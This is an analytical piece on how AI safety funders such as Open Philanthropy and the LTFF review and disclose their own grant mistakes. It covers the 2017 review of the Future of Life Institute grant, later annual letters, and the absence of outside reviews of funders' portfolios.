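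The LTFF's last grants will bring its money back alongside that of Open Philanthropy's main donors. *Closing the LTFF* says that the fund's managers will oversee the distribution of up to three quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also funding. Lightcone Commons waived the 5 percent in fees it would otherwise have charged, because its founder, Oliver Habryka, is one of the LTFF's managers. The managers keep the final decision on the LTFF's share, but when several funders in the round support the same project, they split its cost, so the LTFF and Moskovitz may again pay for the same grant.

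### How funders report their own mistakes

Open Philanthropy once reviewed a single AI safety grant in far more detail than it gives in its recent annual letters. In 2015 it gave $1.186 million to a grants competition run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. The *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the results a year and a half after the funded projects began.

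The review was meant to separate what the competition had achieved from what Open Philanthropy's money had added. Of the 37 projects funded, about eight had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The institute credited the competition with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Open Philanthropy thought its effect on such benefits was probably small, because the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

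It also examined the influence of its adviser Dario Amodei, who sat on the selection panel. Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Four of the ten won grants, and the funder doubted they would have advanced without him. Howie Lempel, who managed Open Philanthropy's side of the grant, thought its involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. The funder also became more worried that some researchers would apply the label "AI safety" to work they had already planned.

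Readers could see how the funder reasoned but could not check its judgements. The review mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their reputations, and its breakdown by quality and type leaves out at least eight of the 37 projects. The main reviewers were Lempel and Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. Staff at the Future of Life Institute also read the review before publication. Still, the review gave critics specific numbers and doubts to challenge. Open Philanthropy seems never to have published anything similar on its OpenAI grant, which was about 25 times larger.

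The letters on 2024 and 2025 cover a whole organisation and are much less specific about AI grants. In the first, Berger admits that the organisation spent slowly on technical work and that it neglected information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, because nobody on the staff was clearly responsible for it. In the second, he admits that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted recent progress better than he had. Both letters name successful AI safety grantees but no failed AI safety grants. Berger mentions that the returns on earlier technical grants disappointed him, but he doesn't say which grants or why.

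Most of these admissions are about doing too little or moving too slowly. They may be correct, but they are easy for a growing funder to make, because the remedy is a larger budget and more staff. An admission that a grant had wasted money or increased the risk from AI would be more useful to a donor deciding how much to trust the funder. Berger comes closest to this when he wonders whether AI safety advocates overstepped in ways that provoked their opponents, but he doesn't say whether any grant contributed.

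Outsiders may also find it harder to look for such mistakes themselves. Berger warned in 2025 that the grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. He was considering retiring it. These other donors supplied about 15 percent of the funder's money in 2024 and roughly 20 percent in 2025. His concern about taking credit for other people's giving was reasonable, but an auditor would need another record of those grants.

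No AI safety funder seems to have an outside reviewer who examines its portfolio on a fixed schedule. The closest arrangement is Giving What We Can's planned evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, but agreeing to it does not commit EA Funds to further reviews. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an outside panel, but it does not assess the results of past grants.

None of these funders seems to keep a public list of criticisms and its responses to them. Open Philanthropy had an anonymous feedback form, and Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in 2024, corrected what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. Berger and Oehlsen cite Open Philanthropy's prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's work as proof that the funder supports people who challenge its thinking, but they don't say what it changed as a result. GiveWell's dashboard of suggestions from its contest shows that a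 funder can publish its decisions on individual criticisms. For the technical grants, a useful entry would have included the date Open Philanthropy decided to build a new team. Outsiders can now only estimate that date from Favaloro's reply to a critic.
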